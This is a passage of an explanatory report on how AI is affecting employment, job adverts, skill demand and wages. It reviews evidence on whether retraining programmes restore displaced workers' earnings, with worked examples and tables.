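The studies of employment mostly agree that employers have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people. Bonin and colleagues found that the Danish shortfall came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Slower hiring of juniors also accounts for most of the change that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found in the United States. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending there too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

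Employers give a similar account. In 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries for its AI Surveys of Employers and Workers. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported some of the preliminary results in *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to layoffs", 2026). Over the past year, 39% of employers that use AI had increased their headcount and 11% had reduced it, while 12% of those that don't use AI had reduced theirs. Employers rarely named AI as the main reason for a reduction.

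Those that did link their cuts to AI had made them as follows:

| How employers cut staff because of AI | Share of these employers |
| --- | --- |
| Paused hiring only | 38% |
| Laid people off only | 28% |
| Did both | 31% |

Hiring freezes were more common than layoffs, but 59% of these employers laid off some staff, and 47% said the cuts had affected beginners more than experienced staff. These percentages describe a small minority of employers, and executives may attribute ordinary cost-cutting to AI to make it seem modern.

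Among employers, 11% of AI users and 12% of non-users cut staff, but these similar shares could also hide cuts caused by AI. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, in which case users would have cut staff less often than other employers if AI had no effect. The Danish comparison of each firm with its own past avoids much of this problem.

In its summary of the survey, published in December 2026, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* identifies early-career workers, low-skilled workers and those at large employers as being at greater risk. The mention of large employers seems to conflict with the Danish evidence, in which only smaller firms fell behind. But a large employer has more departments in which AI might lead to a cut, so it is more likely to report at least one, even if the cut is tiny relative to its workforce.

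This pattern makes the losses easy to overlook. A bookkeeper with a secure job may notice nothing, while one who has to find a new job faces fewer openings. As Kogan and colleagues found with earlier technology, the average loss can be small even when a few people lose a lot.

### Predictions from both sides of the desk

In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, about nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, although 69% of firms used it (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

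They expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. These predictions are roughly consistent, since a firm that produces 0.8% more with workers who are 1.4% more productive needs about 0.6% fewer of them. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

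The predicted cut is small, about one job in 140, and executives' past forecasts suggest some caution about whether employment will fall at all. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% of those surveyed in 2026 reported that it had. Yet the share who expect a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39%. Executives may be wrong again, or they may have been right last year about the cuts but expected them too soon, as AI has become much more capable since then.

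In the OECD's 2026 survey, 71% of employers that use AI expected it to have no effect on their headcount in the coming year. Workers were more worried: 16% seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year, twice the 8% who knew of AI-related cuts at their employer, Kommersant reports. Young people and those without a secondary education were the most likely to be afraid. Past cuts can't show whether workers' fears about the next year are rational.

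The first round of the OECD surveys is a poor baseline for judging whether opinion has changed. It covered over 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers, but only in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. It took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so the workers were describing earlier kinds of AI, such as systems that detect faults on a production line or flag suspicious payments. The results were mostly positive, and the OECD's *Using AI in the workplace* reports that four in five workers said AI had improved their performance and three in five said they enjoyed their work more. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, a working paper on the same round, found better outcomes where employers had trained and consulted their workers, though such employers may treat people better in general.

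### Different jobs, or different work in the same job?

An occupation's exposure score usually stays fixed, so it can't be used to detect changes in the work itself. Wang and colleagues therefore scored job adverts instead of occupations. They sampled 9.4 million of the 188 million adverts that Lightcast collected in the United States between January 2021 and June 2025. One AI model extracted three to ten tasks from each advert, and another rated each task by Eloundou and colleagues' test of whether AI could halve the time it takes. The rating rules stayed the same for every year, so changes in the average score come from changes in the adverts, not progress in AI.

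The average could change because employers advertise a different mix of jobs or because they describe different tasks for the same type of job. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with a standard formula from population research:

change in average exposure = sum of (w₁ − w₀) × E₀ + sum of w₀ × (E₁ − E₀) + sum of (w₁ − w₀) × (E₁ − E₀)

Here w is a job type's share of all adverts and E is its average exposure, with 0 for the starting period and 1 for the later one. A job type is a combination of occupation, industry and seniority. The first sum measures shifted hiring, the second measures redesigned jobs, and the last is an interaction that arises when both happen at once. Suppose there are only two types of job:

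| | Share of adverts before | Share after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeepers | 50% | 45% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Warehouse workers | 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Average exposure** | | | **0.400** | **0.362** |

The shift in hiring lowers the average by 0.02, because warehouse jobs replace some bookkeeping jobs. Redesigning the bookkeeping job lowers it by another 0.02, because bookkeepers do less exposed work. The interaction adds back 0.002, because the redesigned job now makes up a smaller share of the total.

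In the real data from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, shifted hiring accounted for 52% of the change, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction between them for 8.5%. A researcher who looked only at occupations would therefore have missed much of the change. In intermediate jobs, shifted hiring and redesign contributed almost equally. In senior jobs, shifted hiring accounted for 71% of the change and redesign for 24%. In junior jobs, the figures were 60% and 18%, with an unusually large interaction.

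These percentages are shares of a very small change. Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards, which is equivalent to one advert in 67 going from completely exposed to not exposed at all.

The data also don't establish that AI caused the decline in average exposure. Exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and partly recovered after a low in 2023. Some of the decline also has little to do with AI's abilities. For example, remote jobs tend to be highly exposed, and their share of adverts fell from 6.1% to 5.1%, so a push to bring people back to the office would also lower average exposure.

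The redesign of jobs is harder to explain by causes other than AI. It stayed close to zero until the third quarter of 2023, about when versions of ChatGPT for businesses appeared, and then grew. Higher interest rates may lead a firm to hire fewer bookkeepers, but they are no obvious reason to drop report-writing from the job description. The result also held within individual industries. Even so, the mix of employers placing ads may have changed over the years, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have proved a causal effect.

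The method could also miss a major change. If a bookkeeper now produces reports by correcting AI drafts, her employer may still advertise for someone to "prepare financial reports". The task and its score would stay the same, although the skill it requires has changed.

### Which skills do employers ask for now?

To detect changes in skills, researchers have to look at the skills that employers list. Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026), in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, used an AI model to extract them from 75 million adverts in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, posted between September 2018 and December 2023. They sorted the skills into broad groups and estimated how demand changed within detailed occupations as AI became more capable of the work. An average year's progress in AI had the following effects:

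| Skill group | Share of adverts, 2018–2023 | Estimated effect within occupations, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, such as machine learning | 2% | +13.2% |
| Prediction, such as sales forecasting | 4% | +8.6% |
| Data, such as building dashboards | 28% | +2.5% |
| Judgement, decision-making, leadership | 28–59% | No clear change |
| Social, such as teamwork and communication | 87% | −2.5% |

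The growth in demand for AI skills looks dramatic because so few employers ask for them. If the effects are relative to each group's average, the decline in demand for social skills affected far more adverts. On that basis, a 13.2% rise from 2% is only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, while a 2.5% fall from 87% is more than two points a year.

Feimi and colleagues also found that job adverts for exposed occupations increased by about 9% a year relative to others, the opposite of the American results. They conclude that AI is reshaping jobs rather than eliminating them. But their data include only about a year after ChatGPT's release, and their exposure index includes older kinds of AI, such as image recognition. Their conclusion therefore applies mostly to the AI of 2018 to 2022, when office hiring was often strong, and is little evidence of what AI that can do a bookkeeper's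 paperwork will do to jobs.

Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, studied 8.4 million job adverts from 596 American public companies between 2021 and 2024. Each company had advertised at least one job mentioning a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. In adverts that mentioned these tools, cognitive skills such as problem-solving made up a 44% larger share of the required skills than average, and computer skills made up a 79% larger share.

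That comparison doesn't show that AI raised the demand for these skills, because programmers already needed them. Gulati and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how skill requirements changed after ChatGPT's release in types of role that had begun to mention generative AI and in other roles in the same occupation. In the AI roles, the share of social skills fell by 4.5% and the share of computer skills by 8.8%. The share of project management skills rose by 4.1%, but this narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

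AI jobs list many computer skills, but employers emphasize these skills less in such roles than they used to, perhaps because AI now writes much of the code. More programming knowledge may therefore not be the best preparation for these jobs. All of the changes are small, however. The 4.5% fall in social skills' share of the skills listed is about 0.14 percentage points, or one skill in 700.

These two very different studies both found less emphasis on social skills, which is surprising because social skills gain value in Freund and Mann's simulation. Feimi and colleagues suggest that technical skills combined with judgement are replacing some of the social skills within exposed jobs. A more mundane possibility is that employers who add technical requirements to an advert drop the standard phrase about being a team player, even though they still want one just as much. Across all European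 adverts, demand for social skills still grew by 8% between 2018 and 2023.

AI may make jobs simpler or harder depending on how people use it. Chen and colleagues, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that demand fell and skill requirements became simpler in occupations prone to automation. In occupations where AI mostly assists people, demand and skill complexity both rose. The first result fits poorly with Autor and Thompson's model, in which simpler jobs attract more workers. Employers may so far have responded more to the number of tasks that AI removes than to the expertise those tasks required.

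Few employers explicitly ask for AI skills. Gulati and colleagues studied companies that recruit for generative AI, but only about 0.4% of those companies' job adverts mentioned it, though nearly half of American workers already use it in their jobs. Employers may expect people to learn it at work, or may take it for granted, as they do with email.

### Do AI skills pay?

A wage premium for AI skills is the extra pay that a worker receives for being able to build or use AI, compared with a similar worker who can't. It is easy to overestimate if the comparison doesn't account for occupation. In Gulati and colleagues' data, 54% of the adverts that mentioned generative AI were for computing and mathematical jobs. Suppose these jobs pay $60 an hour and all others pay $30, whether or not they involve AI. If 5% of the adverts that don't mention AI are for computing and mathematical jobs, the AI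 adverts will offer an average of about $46 an hour and the others about $32. The gap is nearly 50%, even though no worker in this example is paid more for knowing AI.

A sound estimate of how much AI skills raise pay would have to compare the same job at the same employer with and without the AI requirement. Job adverts are badly suited to this because few give useful information about pay, which is why Liu and Webber did not study wages. A raw comparison of advertised salaries is a poor reason to pay for an AI course.

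There is more evidence on pay in exposed occupations, which is a separate matter. Hartley and colleagues, cited by Liu and Webber, found that wages had risen in occupations exposed to generative AI, with little or no effect on the number of jobs. Johnston and Makridis found that total wages and employment grew on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI substituted more directly for workers. In Denmark, neither Humlum and Vestergaard nor Bonin and colleagues found an effect on pay. The clearest losses have been among freelancers. Several studies found that generative AI reduced demand or earnings for freelance work such as writing and translation.

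A rise in average pay could partly reflect firms hiring fewer beginners, who earn less. Steady pay doesn't prove that a skill has kept its value, as the hourly wages of Flash developers showed. Employees' pay is also slow to fall because firms rarely cut the salaries of people they want to keep.

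## Does retraining restore earnings?

Retraining courses raise earnings on average, but by much less than losing a long-held job reduces them. Some courses have no detectable effect, and a few raise pay by more than a third.

In 1962 the United States set up its first large federal retraining programme, which trained 1.9 million people over the next decade, according to Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 now covers most federal help for jobseekers, including training courses.

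### The dip before the course

The obvious way to measure the benefit of a course is to compare trainees' pay before and after it. This usually exaggerates the benefit, because people tend to enrol just after something has gone wrong at work. Economists call the fall in earnings before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. Earnings often recover from such a dip without any training, as in this invented example:

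| Quarterly pay | A year before | Just before the course | After the course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeper who takes the course | $11,000 | $8,000 | $10,500 |
| Similar bookkeeper who doesn't | $11,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |

The trainee's quarterly pay has risen by $2,500 since she enrolled. Her colleague's has risen by $2,000 without the course, so the course is worth $500 a quarter.

That calculation depends on finding a similar colleague, and people who sign up for courses differ from those who don't. They may be more determined, and so would have done better anyway, or they may know that their prospects are worse. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million records of participation in WIOA programmes. More than three quarters of the people who received formal training earned more afterwards, adjusted for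 inflation. But trainees had started with far lower earnings than other participants, about half as much in 2023, so many had earnings that could not fall much further but could recover a lot. The figure also leaves out anyone with no recorded pay after the programme, a group that probably includes the people who did worst.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Researchers choose at random which applicants to offer training, so the two groups should, on average, be equally determined and have had equally bad luck. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether the usual statistical comparisons with non-participants could reproduce the results of such a trial. They often couldn't, and economists have distrusted those comparisons ever since.

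Trials usually compare everyone who was offered a course with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took one, so they measure the effect of the offer rather than of the training itself. Suppose an offer raises average earnings by $1,000 a year, 70% of people with an offer take the course, and 20% of the others find a similar course elsewhere. The offers have raised the share of people in training by 50 percentage points, so the gain for each extra trainee is $1,000 ÷ 0.5, or $2,000 a year.

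### Can matching replace a trial?

Trials are expensive, and fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 American job training programmes have had one. Researchers usually use matching instead, pairing each trainee with a similar person who did not train. LaLonde's critique applied to small surveys that recorded little about each person. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, tried matching again with tax records covering every American adult from 1999 to 2025.

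The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict earnings from work history, industry, personal characteristics and neighbourhood, using data on people who had not taken part in a programme. They then used it to predict what each of about 105,000 participants would have earned without the programme. A second model estimated how likely each person was to enrol, and a formula combined the two. The estimated benefit of a programme is the difference between what its participants earned and the combined estimate of what they would have earned without it.

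Chetty and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of 37 trials. The typical error was about as large as the trials' own margin of error, and 60% smaller than with older statistical methods. Because tax records may not reveal everything that matters, such as motivation, the researchers use the trials to work out how far wrong the method tends to be, and apply that uncertainty to programmes that have never had a trial.

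This is encouraging for research on training, but it doesn't validate every study that uses matching. The method worked with long work histories and possible matches from a whole country. A study with only a few months of each person's earnings is closer to the ones LaLonde criticised.

### What trials have found

David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 randomised American studies for Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* (2026). Offering people a place raised their employment rate by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person offered a place. Workshift reports that an AI model, Claude Opus, extracted the results from the studies.

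At that rate, the higher earnings would take 13 years to match the cost, ignoring interest. Roodman and Massenkoff estimate that governments recover more than half of their spending through extra tax and lower benefit payments, and that the programmes roughly break even overall.

Much of the $1,000 may come from more people having jobs rather than from higher pay. If a programme raises employment by 2.5 percentage points and the extra workers earn $25,000 a year, this alone adds $625 to average earnings. A course can raise employment by helping people find work sooner, even if employers don't especially value what it taught.

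Other reviews report similar results. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022) covers 40 programmes for unemployed workers and finds that participants' chance of finding a job rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. Wages rose by a small amount, 0.08 of a standard deviation, which would be 80 cents an hour if the standard deviation were $10. Programmes seemed to work better if they taught technical skills, combined classes with practice at work, or partnered with private firms.

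*What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025) reviews 102 trials of training and other help for jobseekers. Only a third of its 668 estimates were positive and statistically significant. Some of the other estimates may come from programmes that worked, because earnings vary so much from person to person that a trial with a few hundred people can easily miss a gain of $1,000 a year. This is probably also why Jacobs and Canedy call the American trials disappointing, with no significant improvements, while a review that pools 56 of them finds a modest improvement.

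In *What Works?* (2018), Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found average effects close to zero in the first year after a programme. The effects were larger after two or three years, especially for programmes that build human capital. People have less time to look for work while they are training, so they start behind those who did not enrol. An evaluation that ends early includes this delay but misses much of the later benefit.

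In the largest test of the American federal workforce system, researchers randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 areas to receive basic services only, basic services plus help from staff, or both plus access to training money. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Fortson and colleagues reported that help from staff had raised earnings after 30 months, but that access to training money had added no clear benefit. Thirty months is a short follow-up for anyone who spent the first year studying. Many people in the other two groups also found training elsewhere, so the trial compared easier access to training with harder access. This makes it a reasonable test of whether more federal training money would have helped these jobseekers, but a poor test of whether taking a course raises a person's pay.

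### Courses with a job at the end

The best results come from sector programmes, which train people for a particular industry where employers are hiring. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four sets of trials covering eight such programmes. Earnings in the year after training rose by about 14% to almost 40%. Participants earned more mainly because they got into better-paid industries and occupations, and partly because more of them had jobs.

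Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* lists the likely reasons. The programmes prepare people for well-paid work, teach skills that other employers will recognise, and help people past barriers that keep them out of good industries. Firms don't offer such training themselves partly because a worker may leave for a competitor after the firm has paid for a widely recognised certificate.

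Sector programmes usually screen applicants for skills such as basic reading and mathematics before the lottery. Comparing winners with losers is still fair, but it shows only what the course does for people who passed the screening. Many of the programmes also serve young adults or people in low-wage work, who have less to regain than a 50-year-old displaced from a career in accounts.

Anthropic reports that attempts to replicate the best programmes have often failed. Consistent with this, Chetty and colleagues found that the effect of a single programme can vary substantially between places and years. Gains were largest in programmes that placed more of their participants in jobs in the target industry, and they lasted even after people left their first job. Replications may therefore fail because they copy the curriculum but lack the original programme's contacts with local employers.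 Some celebrated programmes may also have been partly lucky in their first trial, in which case even a perfect copy would show smaller gains in repeat trials.

Trials also don't measure any harm to people outside them. If ten newly trained payroll clerks get jobs that other applicants would have filled, the trial records ten successes, though no more people are working than before. This matters little for a small programme in a growing industry, but it would matter much more if AI displaced large numbers of office workers who all retrained for the same few occupations. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short in that case.

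### A year of college against a 25% loss

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan had found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs suffered a lasting 25% loss of earnings. In *Estimating the returns to community college schooling for displaced workers* (2005), they linked earnings records to college transcripts for people in Washington State who had lost jobs in the early 1990s. A year's worth of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women.

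A 13% gain makes up only part of a 25% loss. If a woman loses a job that paid $60,000 and finds another at $45,000, a 13% gain raises her earnings to about $50,900, still 15% below where she began. She would need a 33% gain to get back to $60,000.

A year of technical vocational courses, or of mathematics and science, raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women, while less technical courses had low and possibly zero returns. The students chose their own courses, though, so those who took technical subjects may have differed from other students in ways that also raised their pay.

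*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses a comparison that does not depend on workers' own choices. Trade Adjustment Assistance is an American programme that offers retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Government investigators decide which groups of workers qualify, and some approve more cases than others. Two similar groups can therefore get different decisions because different investigators handled their cases, which is almost as good as deciding at random.

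Workers whose cases were approved earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. Hyman attributes the lasting part of the gain to the training rather than the extra unemployment benefits, but approval brought both, so separating their effects requires further assumptions.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum, Munch and Plato followed workers physically injured in accidents at work in *Changing Tracks*. Some enrolled in bachelor's degrees that built on their experience and led to less physical jobs. For example, a builder who can no longer lift might study construction management. Only people with certain earlier vocational training could easily enter these degrees, and the researchers used this difference to estimate the effect. The degrees moved injured workers from disability benefits into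 full-time work, where they earned 25% more than before the accident.

This retraining more than restored earnings, but it was very different from a typical course for jobseekers. A degree takes years, and these workers had substantial public support while they studied. Their loss was also unusual, because an injury takes away the ability to do physical work but leaves the worker's knowledge of the trade as valuable as before. When software makes bookkeeping skills obsolete, the knowledge itself loses value, so a bookkeeper may have less to build on.

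### Retraining workers from exposed jobs

None of these studies tests whether retraining works for people in jobs exposed to AI. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used WIOA records to study this question in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* The August 2025 version draws on more than 1.6 million periods of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023.

The researchers divided occupations at the median of an exposure score that Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock published in 2018. The most common jobs in the more exposed group were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, while those in the less exposed group included warehouse labourer and forklift driver. They also recorded which occupation each trainee aimed for.

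Each trainee was then paired with someone who had received only help with finding a job. The two had to have left the programme in the same year and to have come from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of the exposure scale. Among the people who met these conditions, the researchers chose the closest match on age, sex, education, income status, location and several other characteristics. The estimated benefit is:

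gain from training = average of (trainee's quarterly pay after the programme − matched jobseeker's quarterly pay after the programme)

The table gives the results in 2010 dollars. Each trainee appears twice, once under their previous job and once under their target job, except for a few with no recorded target.

| Trainees | Quarterly pay before | Gain per quarter | Gain as a share of earlier pay |
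| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aiming at more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aiming at less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

Workers from exposed occupations gained 25% less than workers from other occupations ($1,466 against $1,945). Hyman and colleagues also report a 29% penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work, which means that these trainees gained less ($1,039) than trainees from exposed jobs as a whole ($1,466), not that their pay fell. Their gain was 54% smaller than that of trainees who aimed at less exposed work. Differences between the people may explain part of that gap, since those aiming at exposed work already earned more, and the most common exposed and unexposed jobs have little in common.

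### How far to trust the comparison

The estimates are surprisingly large for a federal training programme. The gain of $1,466 a quarter is nearly $6,000 a year, several times the $1,000 that Anthropic found in trials. However, the $1,000 is an average over everyone offered a place, including people who never trained.

Two facts make the matching more credible. Trainees from exposed jobs and their matches had earned within $80 a quarter of each other before the programme, even though the researchers didn't match people on earlier pay. Caseworkers also help decide who gets training, so enrolment doesn't depend only on how keen someone is.

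But the records cover earnings for only the three quarters before the programme, a much shorter period than Chetty and colleagues had. Among workers from exposed occupations, 30% of trainees had a job when they joined, compared with 20% of their matches. Hyman and colleagues attribute this difference to how the programmes work, but having a job may also be a sign of better prospects. Caseworkers could also be steering the most promising people into training. If selection inflated the gains of exposed and unexposed workers equally, the difference between them would not change, so the 25% gap is probably more reliable than the gains themselves.

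Missing records also limit the results. Only 22% of training periods had complete occupation codes, and after further exclusions the main sample contained 108,215 periods. The sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, so it leaves out anyone who trained and found no work. However, including people with zero earnings hardly changed the estimates.

A more basic doubt is whether the exposure score measures exposure to AI. Of the older scores that Bick and colleagues tested, it was the worst at predicting who uses AI. It rates cashiers as highly exposed, though AI chatbots have little to do with operating a till. For most of the period, the results therefore describe people leaving routine clerical and service jobs, which earlier kinds of software also threatened. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their measure partly captures ordinary computerisation in the earlier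 years. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that the workers could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office. Most also had fairly low incomes, and she wouldn't advise everyone to take a course based on these results.

### Which occupations are "AI-retrainable"?

Hyman and colleagues call an occupation "AI-retrainable" if the average trainee leaving it moves to work that is at least as exposed to AI, and pays at least as well, as the matched jobseeker's. Between about 25% and 40% of occupations meet this test, depending on the exposure score. Among highly exposed occupations, only 21% to 23% do.

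They also ranked 23 broad groups of occupations by how far trainees moved towards exposed work and how much their pay rose. Legal work came first. The only other groups with positive scores were computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. Office and administrative support, which includes bookkeepers, came 22nd. Customer service representatives, the most common trainees in that group, tended to go into physical jobs such as truck driving and moving goods.

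The index measures whether people can move towards AI-exposed work, not whether they should, so a high rank is not obviously desirable. Paralegals did well partly because some became insurance claims clerks, whose work a machine could probably do. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver counts against her group, even if she earns more and her new job lasts longer.

### From $1,000 to $3,000 a quarter

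A later version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* extends the data to 2024. For workers from exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Workers from less exposed occupations had high gains throughout. Another abstract of the later version gives the figures as $900 and $2,900, and the number of training periods as 1.9 million.

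The two versions' main findings conflict less than they seem to. If about 23% of trainees gained $3,000 and the rest gained $1,000, the average gain would be $1,466. The August version already reported that recent years accounted for most of the benefit. The later version reports a trend instead of a single average, and workers from exposed jobs appear much less disadvantaged in it.

Hyman and colleagues changed their explanation for the rise more than their estimates. In August, they emphasised the tight labour market. When employers are short of applicants, they consider people they would normally ignore, and a certificate may help them choose. This conflicts with Card, Kluve and Weber, who found signs that programmes work better when jobs are scarce. In the later version, Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent,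 to more courses in skills that complement AI.

Both explanations could be true, since a shortage of drivers and nurses makes it easier for a cashier to move into those jobs and also raises her pay once she does. If the $3,000 gain came mostly from a strong labour market, it may disappear in a slump. It could last longer if trainees gained because they left work that was losing value, at least until too many others make the same move.

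Jacobs and Canedy conclude from records of the same federal programme that it rarely moves people into work less open to automation. They found that 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. However, only about 5% of the people in their data received any training, and Hyman and colleagues study that minority, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. After training, heavy truck driving became the most common occupation among trainees, at 16%, and the share in registered nursing reached 5%.

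The teams also measure different risks. Jacobs and Canedy score jobs by how routine they are, not by their exposure to AI. A cashier who becomes a truck driver takes a job less exposed to AI, but the work may be just as repetitive. Someone who leaves a warehouse for an office may find less repetitive work that is more exposed to AI.

The data on retraining end in 2024. Most trainees chose their courses before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, and before AI agents could handle much office work. The results show that workers could leave exposed jobs profitably while other employers were hiring, but not what would happen if AI reduced the number of office jobs in many industries at once, or if robots started doing the physical jobs that many trainees moved into.

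### When does a course pay for itself?

Earnings gains after a course have to be weighed against any fees the worker paid and any wages they went without. Trainees from exposed occupations spent about five quarters in the programme, compared with about three for their matches. Not all of the extra time was unpaid, but someone used to earning $11,000 a quarter would lose $22,000 over two quarters without wages.

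Suppose that fees and lost pay come to $22,000 in total. After the course, the worker earns g dollars more in the first quarter than she would have otherwise, and this gain then shrinks by a fraction d every quarter. After n quarters, she has gained:

total gain = g × (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

The table uses gains of $1,000 and $3,000, both fading by 5% a quarter.

| Quarters after the course | Total from a $1,000 gain | Total from a $3,000 gain |
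| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $3,710 | $11,130 |
| 8 | $6,732 | $20,195 |
| 9 | $7,395 | $22,185 |
| 20 | $12,830 | $38,491 |
| 40 | $17,430 | $52,289 |
| No limit | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The larger gain, which is three times the smaller one, repays the cost in nine quarters. The smaller gain never repays it, however long the worker lives, because its total can't exceed g ÷ d, which is $20,000.

Whether the course pays for itself depends just as much on how quickly the gain fades. If the $1,000 gain didn't fade, it would repay the cost in 22 quarters. If it shrank by 0.3% a quarter, close to the rate of decline Walter and Lee found in the pay advantage from German education, it would take 23. The course can pay for itself only if the gain shrinks by less than about 4.5% a quarter.

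The example assumes that the gain fades by 5% a quarter, which is reasonable. At that rate, 13% of the gain remains after ten years, whereas the benefit of Trade Adjustment Assistance had vanished by then. Nobody yet knows the rate for workers leaving AI-exposed jobs. The August version of the study by Hyman and colleagues follows trainees for three quarters after the programme, and even a $3,000 gain takes three times as long to cover the $22,000.

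## Who can adapt, and who pays for it?

A bookkeeper who gives up $22,000 to retrain needs savings to live on and enough working years left to earn the money back. Living near other employers and having skills they want also helps. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) combines these four advantages into an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of American workers. It then compares the index with the 2023 exposure ratings.

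### Measuring the capacity to move

| Component | Measure for each occupation | Correlation with AI exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings | Median wealth outside homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | 0.59 |
| Local labour market | Workers per square mile in the areas where its workers are | 0.43 |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to other occupations, especially large and growing ones | 0.23 |
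| Age (counts against) | Share of workers aged 55 or over | 0.15 |

Similarity here is one minus the distance that Gathmann and Schönberg used, applied to O*NET's ratings of skills and work activities. The score for transferable skills is a weighted average:

transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

The sums run over the occupations a worker could move to, and growth is the government's forecast for 2024 to 2034. Suppose a bookkeeper has only two alternatives. Payroll work has 1 million jobs, a similarity of 0.9 and forecast growth of −10%, while sales has 3 million jobs, a similarity of 0.5 and forecast growth of 10%. Her score is 0.59, much closer to the similarity for sales than to that for payroll work. The score may undervalue a single excellent alternative, since she needs only one job.

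After limiting extreme values, Manning and Aguirre calculate how many standard deviations each occupation is from the average on each component. They reverse the sign for age and give all four components equal weight. Suppose an occupation is 0.8 standard deviations below average on savings, 0.5 below on transferable skills, 0.1 above on its local labour market and 1.0 above on its share of older workers. Its combined score is (−0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 1.0) ÷ 4, or −0.55. If 21% of American workers are in occupations with lower scores, its index is 0.21.

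In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) find that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86% of them are women. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, the two groups would have about 18.6 million and 9.3 million workers. Web designers and marketing managers have adaptive capacity scores close to 1, while secretaries score 0.14 and payroll clerks 0.15.

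In another version of the abstract, which covers 300 occupations with 91.9% of the workforce, Manning and Aguirre find only 3.3 million workers (2.5%) with high exposure and low adaptive capacity. The fuller version counts 2.8 million more of these workers but only 2.4 million more highly exposed workers in total, so some occupations have probably moved across a cut-off. The wider coverage is the one documented change, but it may not explain the whole difference.

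Reclassifying a few occupations could change the count substantially, because only ten make up the 6.1 million. General office clerks account for 2.5 million, and their index of 0.22 is just below the cut-off of 0.25. Raising the cut-off to 0.30 would add 1.3 million people, mostly receptionists. But the share of highly exposed workers with above-median capacity is similar in both versions, at 69% and 71%. The finding that most exposed workers are relatively well placed is therefore much firmer than either count of those who are not.

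### What the index leaves out

Exposed workers score well mostly because they have savings and live in dense labour markets. Easily transferable skills contribute much less. Savings let people search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance worth two months' pay did not significantly raise later wages. A programmer with savings can pay her rent while she searches, but employers may no longer want her skills. Graduates may also lose more when displaced. In one study they cite, displacement cut graduates' wages by 20%, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, though Swedish research found smaller losses among the better educated.

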